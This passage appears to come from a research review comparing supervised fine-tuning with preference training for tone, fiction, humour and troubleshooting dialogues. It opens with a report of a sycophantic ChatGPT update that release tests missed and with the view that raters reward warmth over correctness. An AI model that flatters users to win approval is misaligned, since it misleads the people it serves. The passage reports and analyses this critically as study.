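The tests before release missed the same problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. In this case, the experts' vague judgement was a better guide than a larger amount of precise feedback.

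The risk was not new. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues, first released in 2023, as suggesting that human raters reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. Users did get some of that control, as a help page from later in 2025, which Ibrahim's team cites, covers customising ChatGPT's personality. Choosing a personality helps with differences in taste, but users who choose the most agreeable one may be those who most need a chatbot that disagrees with them.

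### Approval now and benefit later

The case against supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is weak for tone. SFT on a few thousand rewritten replies made five models sound warmer to human raters, and SFT on texts a model wrote itself seems to have made a character's voice more stable. Preference labels may help refine a tone, but these experiments do not show that developers need them to create one.

The case for using judgements is stronger when the goal is perceived empathy, because a reply that makes one person feel understood may annoy another, and a fixed example doesn't include the person's reaction. RLVER shows that a model can learn a great deal from simulated users' reactions. It remains unproven that real users would feel the same way, or that SFT on the best simulated conversations would do much worse.

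None of these studies followed users to see whether they were better off. A thumbs-up in the conversation about the sister would come before the user tells the family, before anyone learns why the sister was silent, and without the sister's input. Measuring long-term satisfaction would capture more of this, but a user can stay satisfied with a chatbot that encouraged a needless feud.

Benefits are also much harder to measure than approval. If 70% of users prefer one reply to another, about 50 comparisons are usually enough to detect the preference. Suppose instead that the better reply raises the share of users who make up with their sisters from 50% to 55%. Detecting that increase by the usual statistical standards would take more than 1,500 users for each reply, and developers would have to contact them all again later. Developers therefore have a strong practical reason to train on immediate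 approval, even when they know it is the wrong target.

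## Creative writing

Readers judge fiction partly on voice, freedom from cliché, originality and plot. Some of these qualities are much easier to demonstrate than others.

Voice is the easiest quality to teach with SFT, because it runs through almost every sentence. A page by a distinctive author shows how long the sentences are, which words the narrator prefers and what the narrator notices. The SFT loss weights all tokens equally, which is a weakness when a joke depends on its last word but suits a quality spread across the whole page.

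A cliché is a phrase that other writers have overused, so identifying one requires more than a single text. A large set of demonstrations can help because it shows how often each phrase appears. If a novelist never writes "a testament to", a model that reproduces her habits will hardly ever write it either. Comparing two texts may be less informative. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which matches collections of model-written text to collections of human writing, found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words in the English model text and never in the human reference collection. At that rate, a 450-word excerpt has about a 7% chance of containing it. A judge comparing two excerpts would usually not see the phrase, and a single use looks harmless.

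A story's originality also depends on other texts. Training a model to imitate original stories can work against originality, because a story that copies another's twist is not original. Comparing pairs of stories helps only partly, since a single pair does not show whether the model keeps writing the same story.

A finished story shows one plot that works. Comparing it with another version can show that a different ending would have been more satisfying. Keeping a plot coherent over several chapters is a separate problem because errors build up.

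### Imitating one author at a time

The best evidence that SFT can be enough concerns voice. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same prompts.

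The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They built the training pairs in three steps:

1. They split the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt.
3. The description, the author's name and a word count became the prompt, and the original excerpt became the response.

Every demonstration was therefore the novelist's own prose, and only the prompt was artificial. The researchers left out the passages that the models would have to recreate in the test, and they used no preference labels. The data ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami, but having more text from an author did not lead to better results.

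Readers compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt without knowing who had written either. For quality, they chose the better-written one. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates served as general readers.

The study reports the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of that choice are p/(1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are (1 − p)/p. Dividing one by the other gives

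OR = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 1 means an even split, and higher values favour the AI. Because the ratio squares the odds of choosing the AI excerpt, it makes readers' preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The table gives each odds ratio with the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

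| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions, decisively for style but more modestly for quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63% of choices. There was only one fine-tuned excerpt per author, so the right-hand column is based on 30 pieces of AI writing.

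Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if readers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. On the quality of the prompted models' excerpts, kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers. If both options are equally popular, two experts would agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. For the fine-tuned models' excerpts, the experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67. Their kappa for style fell from 0.58 to 0.54, although the paper describes both as increases. General readers' kappa stayed at 0.26 or below.

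General readers slightly preferred the quality of the prompted models' prose, while experts rejected it about three times out of four. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have learned to favour writing that experts disliked.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study, gives some of the readers' reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and ease of reading, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI excerpt in 62% afterwards. These percentages differ from those in the table, probably because they count the majority verdict on each pair (124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90 would give the same percentages). The companion study had 131 general readers, but its 28 experts and its design appear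 to be the same as in the study it accompanies, so it is not an independent replication.

It also includes interviews with 21 of the writers, held after they learned that they had preferred some AI excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned the criteria they had used. Expert labels may therefore depend partly on what the judge knows about a text's source.

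### How much do clichés explain?

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of recognisable AI habits, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from the prompted models but 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Among the prompted models' excerpts, those with higher Pangram scores did worse with experts.

To measure how much of this link clichés explained, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then independently marked which ones they considered clichés, and the team counted only those both had marked. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices before fine-tuning, and for 1.3% afterwards, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero.

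This supports the explanation only weakly. Even with two other measured features of style included, about three quarters of the original link remains unexplained. Pangram's scores hardly varied after fine-tuning, so there was little variation left for clichés to explain. SFT clearly removed whatever Pangram detects, but the analysis does not establish which of those traits the experts had disliked.

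### A definite target or a cure for bad habits

The study didn't test whether people or models could invent a plot, because the prompt supplied the events of each passage, and 450 words are too few to show whether a voice holds up over a novel. The prompted models all date from 2024, and newer ones may follow sample excerpts more closely. The results for the fine-tuned models reflect SFT with light editing, since the team replaced outputs that copied the author's text or left out required content, then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies.

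Two explanations of the reversal remain, and they have different implications for preference training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be enough when the target is definite. The instruction "write like Han Kang" largely settles whose standard applies, which "write well" leaves open, and her books contain thousands of examples of the target style. Naming an audience also largely settles the standard for an ambiguous request.

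The other explanation is that SFT undid habits caused by earlier preference training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with human feedback before the researchers fine-tuned it. The researchers attribute its safe, polite default voice to post-training, and note that the Tulathimutte model recovered that author's bawdy vocabulary. If this explanation is right, SFT mainly restored a range that the pretrained model already had, and the experiment is weaker evidence of what SFT could do alone.

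### Where stock phrases come from

The second explanation holds only if preference training caused the habits. Some evidence links stock phrases to the training that follows pretraining. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* found "a testament to the" mainly in models tuned to follow instructions, while pretrained models rarely or never used it. But this later training usually includes both demonstrations and preferences, so the difference does not show which was responsible.

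Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a more direct link between tuning and word overuse. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, one pretrained and one fully tuned, continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often as the pretrained one. It used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version did, and 813 of those were also more common in its continuations than in the abstracts' real endings.

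The researchers then tested whether people like such words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one containing many more of the overused words. They chose that version in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that passed the quality checks.

Even this slight preference can matter, because training amplifies it. In the Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, the preference optimum multiplies the relative odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. A factor of 29 would require a β of about 0.03, even if a single word had caused the whole preference. The favoured abstracts contained several overused words, so each word's effect was presumably smaller. Human preferences could therefore explain part of the overuse,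 but explaining all of it would require a weak penalty (a low β) or repeated rounds of training. Both abstracts in each pair also came from the tuned model, and scientific abstracts may be a poor guide to fiction.

Demonstrations are another possible cause. The testament phrase appears in models from different companies, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* suggests that it spreads when developers train on other models' text. If so, SFT would pass the habit on, whatever first produced it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of emphatic self-correction ("not a setback but a beginning"), also points to advertising copy and motivational posts in pretraining data. It describes the link to preference tuning as an inference from research on single words. However, pretraining text cannot fully explain the testament phrase, since pretrained models seldom write it.

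Telling a model to avoid clichés does not reliably prevent them. In one test in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, such an instruction raised the concentration of stock story openings from 32.5% to 53.8%. A version of Google's Gemma model trained with Antislop had about half the original concentration in English, but its most common Spanish opening remained.

*Antislop* (2025) trains a model on preference pairs that a program builds without anyone judging them. The program finds phrases that the model uses more often than people do, then creates pairs in which the version without the phrase is preferred. Training on these pairs suppressed the phrases more effectively than ordinary DPO, with little measured loss of quality. Preference training can evidently reduce stock phrases as well as spread them.

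### Learning from screenwriters, students and votes

The single-author models were not compared with models that also learned from preferences, so their success does not rule out a further gain from preference learning. Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba measured such a gain for stories in general in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026). They began with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received extra pretraining on stories, then ran SFT on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, using prompts that other models had reconstructed from the text. This closely resembles the single-author method, except that the excerpts covered many genres and styles.

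Next, they trained a reward model that writes out an analysis of two stories before choosing one. Professional screenwriters judged more than 4,000 pairs for this purpose, and the team added pairs on which several language models agreed. The reward model matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the story-writing model on its own outputs.

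On 300 new prompts, people preferred the reinforcement learning model's story in 72.4% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 17.5%, with 10.1% ties. Excluding ties, the reinforcement learning model won about 80% of the time, a large gain over an SFT baseline trained on real novels.

The winning model had more training, practised on its own text and received judgements of it, so this comparison does not show which of these differences mattered. To isolate the effect of the reward model, Li and colleagues trained another story-writing model with the same reinforcement learning method but the standard reward model. The full system beat it 62.7% of the time, so a better reward model seems to have produced better stories. It is less clear how much the screenwriters contributed. The main text credits them with the original labels, but an appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations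 and then also mentions human judgements.

Two other projects trained models to judge stories but not to write them. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would score 25%. For most of the AI-written stories, language models made the initial rankings, and students of English checked them or ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%. The team's reward model scored 75.0% when built on Qwen3-8B, but only 61.4% when built on Llama-3.1-8B.

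Their roughly 100,000 training pairs were mostly created automatically. In about 30,000, a language model deliberately damaged a human story, for instance by spoiling its ending. About 6,000 used readership figures from a literary website, and in many of the rest a language model chose the better story. When the team first tried pairing human stories directly with AI ones, the reward model scored below 30% on the test, probably because it had learned to recognise surface differences instead of quality.

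Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models did much worse when the preferred story was written by a human and the rejected ones by AI. A model trained with such a reward model would move towards standard AI prose, as the habit-undoing explanation requires. The new reward model did better on these pairs. In a best-of-n test with 16 stories per prompt, its choice ranked below a rival reward model's less than 30% of the time. The paper does not compare the selected stories with those from a model trained by SFT on good fiction.

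*LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) took its labels from votes on a Reddit forum where people write stories to a shared prompt. Vote counts are a rough measure of quality, since earlier stories have longer to collect votes. The team therefore kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later, and balanced the set so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. A reward model trained on a much larger set that was not corrected for posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy.

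With the filtered data, the best reward models predicted the voters' choice 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing. The single-author study hardly tested these qualities of plot and invention. The researchers also had 46 crowd workers compare the stories that a reward model had ranked best and worst among 64 by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The workers' choices supported the model's rankings, although telling the best of 64 from the worst is easier than choosing between two good drafts.

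| Study | Who judged | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Screenwriters, supplemented by language models | 72.4% wins, 17.5% losses, 10.1% ties |
| Xia and colleagues | Students and language models for the test; mostly automatic labels for training | Not measured |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | Not measured |

### Separating the explanations

The Alibaba result fits the idea that SFT needs a definite target. Experts preferred excerpts from models fine-tuned on one author's books to excerpts by trained writers, while Alibaba's SFT on many authors' books left much room for improvement. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because readers compared the single-author models with people and the Alibaba model with another model.

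A better experiment would start from two versions of the same open model, one only pretrained and the other also trained on preferences. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of each version on a single author's books and another copy on an equal amount of good fiction by many authors. Expert readers would again compare the results with human excerpts, and the two explanations predict different outcomes.

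| Test | If SFT needs a definite target | If SFT undoes bad habits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt both versions with sample excerpts, without SFT | Both do poorly | The pretrained version does much better |
| Train the preference-trained version on many authors | Small gain | Nearly as large a gain as from one author |
| Train the pretrained version on one author | Large gain | Small gain, since it has few habits to undo |

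Both explanations could be partly right, and the results would then fall in between. To find out whether SFT is enough, the researchers would also need to train the single-author models further on expert comparisons. If readers could not tell the models' writing before this extra training from their writing after it, the books alone would have been enough to capture that author's voice.

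## Humour

Humour combines several of the difficulties that critics of SFT point to. A joke needs words that the reader does not expect. Audiences laugh at different things, and members of the same audience often disagree about what is funny. Research on humour covers both ranking jokes and writing them, and a model that improves at one may not improve at the other.

### Surprise and likely words

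Ajayi and Mitra (2026) argue in *HumorGen* that training a model to predict the next token conflicts with the surprise that comedy requires. But SFT trains a model to copy what comedians wrote, including the surprises, so a model that matched their probabilities exactly would surprise readers as often as they do.

Much of the conflict arises after training, when developers generate text from the model. Suppose that after a set-up, the model gives the obvious ending a probability of 30% and each of ten good punchlines 3%. Sampling from these probabilities produces a good punchline as often as the obvious ending, but always choosing the most likely ending never produces a good punchline. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5, which makes text more predictable, squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The obvious ending is then ten times as common as all the good punchlines together.

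An unlikely ending is not automatically funny. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul et al., 2026) draws on a theory in which a joke creates a mismatch with the reader's expectations and then resolves it in a way that makes sense. A random word at the end creates the mismatch but does not resolve it.

Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, use prompts to search for both parts. Given a cartoon of an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups, their system identifies the mismatch, follows associations from coffee to milk to cow, and writes "HR says we can expense a cow now". They report an average improvement of about 7% over rival methods, using automatic measures and human judgement. The system looks up related jokes in a database but involves no new training, so a model can produce at least some of the surprise it seems to lack without being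 retrained.

Without such help, a model may fall back on stock jokes. Ajayi and Mitra cite a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which 90% of ChatGPT's 1,008 jokes repeated the same 25. The repetition could come from the demonstrations ChatGPT was trained on or from its preference training.

### Whose laughter counts

People agree only moderately about jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.49 for annotations of puns. If there were two equally common labels, two annotators would agree about three times in four. Ajayi and Mitra asked three people to pick the funnier joke in 60 pairs. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.412 for the three raters and a model judge together, which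 seems too high to fit the other figures.

Experts and crowds can disagree too. Vural and colleagues tested one professional captionist on entries to the *New Yorker* magazine's weekly contest, in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon. The captionist scored 100% on tests built from the contest's finalists. When readers' votes decided which caption was better, the captionist scored 60% on pairs far apart in the voting and 40% on closer pairs, while people without such experience scored 54.7% and 52.3% respectively. The researchers suggest that experts value originality and craft, while crowds prefer jokes that are easier to get. One expert is weak evidence for that explanation, but the scores show that "human level" depends on who sets the standard.

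Language models seem to agree with each other about what is funny more than they agree with people. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 4,947 rounds of Cards Against Humanity. In this party game, players complete a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. The models chose the same card as a human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Pairs of models agreed with each other 21% to 45% of the time. Part of that agreement came from shared habits, such as a preference for certain topics.

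Each round records only one player's choice, so even a perfect judge of popular taste would often fail to predict it. Still, choosing the most popular card would have matched the player's choice 19% of the time, more often than any of the models did. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weak evidence that people would laugh.

### Training a model to rank captions

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned the *New Yorker* caption contest into a test of humour for AI. Given a cartoon and five captions, the best model that worked from the image picked the caption written for that cartoon 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released more than 250 million reader ratings of 2.2 million captions.

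Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, used these ratings to train GPT-4o to choose the funnier of two captions. Their easier test paired a caption from the top ten with one ranked around 1,000th. The harder test paired captions ranked 30th to 39th with those ranked 300th to 309th. The training set contained 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons, and testing used 100 other cartoons.

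| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o trained on readers' preferences | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

After training, the model did slightly better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best one. The comparison is approximate, because the experts judged only 50 cartoons and saw the images, while the model read descriptions that people had checked and corrected. The model also read explanations that OpenAI's o1-preview had written for each joke. Without them, the trained model still reached 79.4% on the easier pairs.

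The gain from training may be smaller than the table suggests. The paper describes the 67.3% as the result of its best prompting, but elsewhere reports about 76% for GPT-4o with similar prompts. Measured from 76%, training added about six points instead of fifteen. Asking the model to judge as a lawyer, a literature student or a famous cartoon editor added three points at most, so the model learned something from examples of readers' choices that it didn't get from descriptions of possible readers.

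The team trained the model with SFT. Each prompt contained two captions, and the target response was the one readers' votes favoured. Preference labels produced the improvement without DPO, a reward model or reinforcement learning, because in a judging task a preference label is itself a demonstration of the right answer.

Vural and colleagues tested SFT and reinforcement learning separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at ranking finalists was 55.1% before training, 56.9% after SFT alone on written reasoning about jokes, and 59.0% after reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded correct choices. Combining the two with extra pretraining on humour raised accuracy to 64.4%. They call the SFT stage the main source of improvement, but by these figures reinforcement learning alone improved accuracy more than SFT alone.

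### Six personas and one model judge

A model that can recognise a good caption may still be unable to write one. The clearest evidence that SFT can be enough for writing jokes comes from Ajayi and Mitra, who built their training data in stages:

1. They defined six comic personas based on theories of humour. The neurotic worries about tiny details, the cynic attacks hypocrisy, the observer notices everyday absurdities, the wordsmith makes puns, the optimist cheerfully misreads bad news, and the absurdist follows dream logic.
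2. For each of 1,200 prompts, such as news headlines, two teacher models wrote four jokes in each persona. This gave 24 jokes per prompt and about 28,800 in all.
3. Another model, Llama 3.3-70B, compared the jokes for each prompt in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into a ranking.
4. They ran SFT on the ten highest-ranked jokes for each prompt, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

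They then trained the SFT model further in two ways. DPO used pairs of jokes, one from the top five and one from the bottom five. O-GRPO used all 24 jokes and gave higher-ranked ones more weight. The table shows Elo ratings from two model judges on 400 new prompts.

| Training | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 643 | 703 |
| SFT on the top ten jokes | 1128 | 1132 |
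| SFT, then DPO | 1124 | 1138 |
| SFT, then O-GRPO | 1071 | 1080 |

By the Llama judge's ratings, the SFT model would beat the original about 94% of the time. The differences between SFT and DPO are within the margin of error, and O-GRPO made the jokes worse. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that well-chosen data matters more than preference training.

But the judge's preferences had already shaped the SFT data, so the experiment tests whether using the same ranking a second time adds anything. Unsurprisingly, it added little. SFT on ten randomly chosen jokes per prompt would show how much the first use contributed.

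The preference training was also offline. Its pairs contained the teachers' good and bad jokes, so the student never learned from judgements of its own attempts. The neurotic wrote 28% of the preferred jokes and 5% of the rejected ones, while the wordsmith wrote 5% of the preferred and 31% of the rejected. A model could therefore lower its DPO loss considerably by favouring anxious rambling over puns, without learning what makes either funny.

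O-GRPO is even weaker evidence against preference training, because it amounts to weighted SFT. The weight on joke i is

wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ)

where Aᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the joke's score exceeds the average for its prompt. Ajayi and Mitra say that the method spent much of its effort suppressing weak jokes. But every weight is positive, so the loss rewards the model for making each of the 24 jokes more likely, including the 14 that the SFT stage had left out. That may explain the poorer results. A variant with flatter weights, which gave weak jokes more influence, did worse still.

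Human evidence for the main finding is very limited. Of the 60 pairs that the three raters judged, only five compared SFT with DPO, far too few to detect a moderate difference. The Llama judge, which had also selected the training data, matched the raters' majority choice on 58.3% of the 60 pairs, a rate that guessing would equal or exceed about one time in eight. The Qwen judge ranked the models similarly, but Fettach and colleagues found that models can agree with each other even when they disagree with people.

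The result has some precedent. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared SFT with two preference methods, DPO and reinforcement learning, on captions and reported that both preference methods had limitations for creative work. Their models are now old, so this is mainly of historical interest.

When Ajayi and Mitra trained their SFT model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up Shaun Eli, its rating from the Llama judge fell from 1128 to 666. They attribute the drop to the material being intended for live performance. Models trained on a single novelist's books did well, but people rather than a model judged their writing. Human readers might have rated the comedian's style more highly than Llama did.

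### Choosing one joke out of fifty

SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, included a task on writing jokes. Entrants had to base a joke on a headline or include specified words, and human judges compared the jokes in pairs. According to Tikhonov and Ivanov, their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the jokes without being fine-tuned for the task. They listed and refined associations with the prompt, then combined these into 50 candidate jokes. Automatic checks removed near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules. A separate preference model then ranked the rest.

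To build the preference model, the researchers collected 2,543 human comparisons of jokes on a website called Humor Arena. A language model described how the two jokes in each training pair differed, and the researchers reduced these descriptions to 17 features, such as a clear punchline, exaggeration and dark humour. For a new pair, a language model judged which joke showed more of each feature, and a simple regression predicted the winner from these judgements.

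On the arena data, this method predicted people's choices 77% of the time. Scoring each joke separately on the same features and picking the higher score was right 45% of the time, and simply asking a language model which joke was better was right 37% of the time. Both results are worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic bias in those methods or a problem with the test. The 77% is still well above guessing, but the gap between 77% and 45% may exaggerate the advantage of comparing jokes directly.

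The preference model performed worse with other audiences. Tikhonov and Ivanov also trained versions on votes from Reddit and on judgements by paid assessors, then tested each version on all three sets of preferences.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
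| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The version trained on Reddit votes performed close to chance on the other datasets, while the one trained on paid assessors' choices transferred fairly well. The datasets differ in both their jokes and their judges, so either difference could explain the drop.

This matters for choosing among many jokes. Suppose the funniness of 50 candidates follows a bell curve, and so do the judge's errors. If a judge predicts the funnier joke in a random pair with accuracy a, its favourite will on average be

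2.25 × sin(π(a − ½))

standard deviations funnier than a typical candidate. At 77% accuracy, that is 1.7 standard deviations, about the level of the best 5% of jokes. At 61%, it is 0.8, about the level of the best 22%. At 51%, the judge might as well choose at random.

The contest result does not show how much this selection contributed. The candidates came from three strong models and a careful brainstorming method, so a random choice among them might also have done well. The team had hoped to adapt the preference model to the contest's audience, but the competition did not allow it, so they used the arena preferences. They also used the same 17 features for Chinese and Spanish, which may mean either that some preferences carry over between languages or that the quality of the candidates mattered more.

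### Where the judgements enter

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each system used judgements at a different point.

| Study | Task | Whose judgements | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Ranking captions | Contest voters | As the target responses in SFT |
| Ajayi and Mitra | Writing jokes | A language model | In choosing demonstrations for SFT, then again in DPO and O-GRPO |
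| Tikhonov and Ivanov | Writing jokes | Visitors to Humor Arena | In choosing among finished jokes |

Both joke-writing systems generate many candidates and use comparisons to discard the worse ones. Ajayi and Mitra do this before training, so their model learns to write more jokes like the selected ones. Tikhonov and Ivanov do it each time someone asks for a joke. All of the writing models had already been through their developers' own training, so neither result shows what a model could do with demonstrations alone.

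The evidence for using judgements for humour is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of training on them. Neither writing experiment trained a model on people's judgements of its own jokes. The most useful comparison would test online reinforcement learning against SFT on selected jokes and selection without further training, using the same starting model and human preferences throughout and new people as judges.

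Until then, the choice may depend on how often the audience changes. Selecting from 50 candidates takes extra computation for every joke, while SFT on the winners does most of that computation once, up front. But for a new audience, a developer can refit a 17-feature preference model with a few thousand comparisons, whereas a model fine-tuned for the old one would also need new training data.

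## Troubleshooting dialogues

Unlike humor, troubleshooting has an objective test of success, which is whether the fault goes away. Fixing the fault is hard because the model cannot see the equipment and depends on what the user notices, reports and does.

Suppose a user writes "My internet is down". The laptop's Wi-Fi may be off, the router may have frozen, or the cable to the router may have come loose. The internet light on the router is green in the first case, orange in the second and red in the third.

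### A log that went well

In a support company's log, an expert dealing with this problem asks what colour the light is, and the user says red. The expert tells the user to push the cable in at both ends. The light turns green and a web page loads.

A model trained on this log by SFT will probably do well if the next user also says red. But she might answer, "There are five lights and they all look fine." In the log, the user answered the question clearly, so the model may take "fine" to mean green and send her to the laptop's settings. An expert would ask about the light next to the globe symbol.

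False reports are harder to catch. Suppose the router has frozen and the model tells the user to restart it. She restarts her laptop instead and writes, "Done, still not working." A model trained on accurate reports will rule out the router, which is the real cause, then check the cable and the Wi-Fi, and may end up blaming an outage. An expert would have asked whether the lights on the router went out.

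Compounding error starts with a mistake by the model, but here the user took the conversation somewhere the training data didn't cover. Developers can prepare the model for much of this with SFT on logs of conversations with confused users. However, if the model words its questions less clearly than the expert did, users will misunderstand them in ways that no expert's log contains. To cover those cases, developers need the model's own conversations, with either an expert's corrections, as in DAgger, or a signal about how each one ended.

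### The reply that wins and the conversation that follows

Judging single replies creates a different problem, because the judge may well prefer a list of fixes to a clarifying question. If a user writes "My internet is down", a list of all three fixes is certain to contain the right one, while "What colour is the internet light on your router?" contains none. Model judges showed a similar preference when Zhang's team tested them on underspecified requests.

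*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied complete code that also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked how the user wanted the text split. A model judge rated the complete code as more helpful. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the resulting conversations, the one that followed from the question scored much higher.

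A question isn't always the better choice, however. Suppose the Wi-Fi is the cause 50% of the time, the router 30% and the cable 20%. A model that guesses tries the fixes in that order and needs on average

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 fixes

If the model first asks about the light, the question takes one exchange (a message and the user's reply), and the model then needs only one fix. Which approach is faster depends on how long a fix takes and how reliably the user reads the light.

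| | Exchanges if the model guesses first | Exchanges if it asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Each fix takes one exchange | 1.7 | 2 |
| Each fix takes three exchanges | 5.1 | 4 |
| Each fix takes three, and the user names the wrong colour 20% of the time | 5.1 | 4.9 |

In the last row, if the first fix fails, the model that asked tries the other two in random order. It needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3 fixes on average, or 3.9 exchanges plus the question. If the user got the colour wrong more than about a quarter of the time, guessing would be faster. A confident user might do even better with the full list, because she could work through it alone. A judge who sees only the first reply has to guess how reliable and confident the user is and how the rest of the conversation would go.

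### Requests revealed a piece at a time

There is good evidence that models do worse when users supply information gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. The tasks included writing code and database queries, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rephrasing it to fit the conversation.

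The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction and condition. Scores averaged 39% lower, in relative terms, than when the models received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

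Laban's team then separated lost ability from lost reliability. They measured ability by a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), which fell by 16%, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from run to run.

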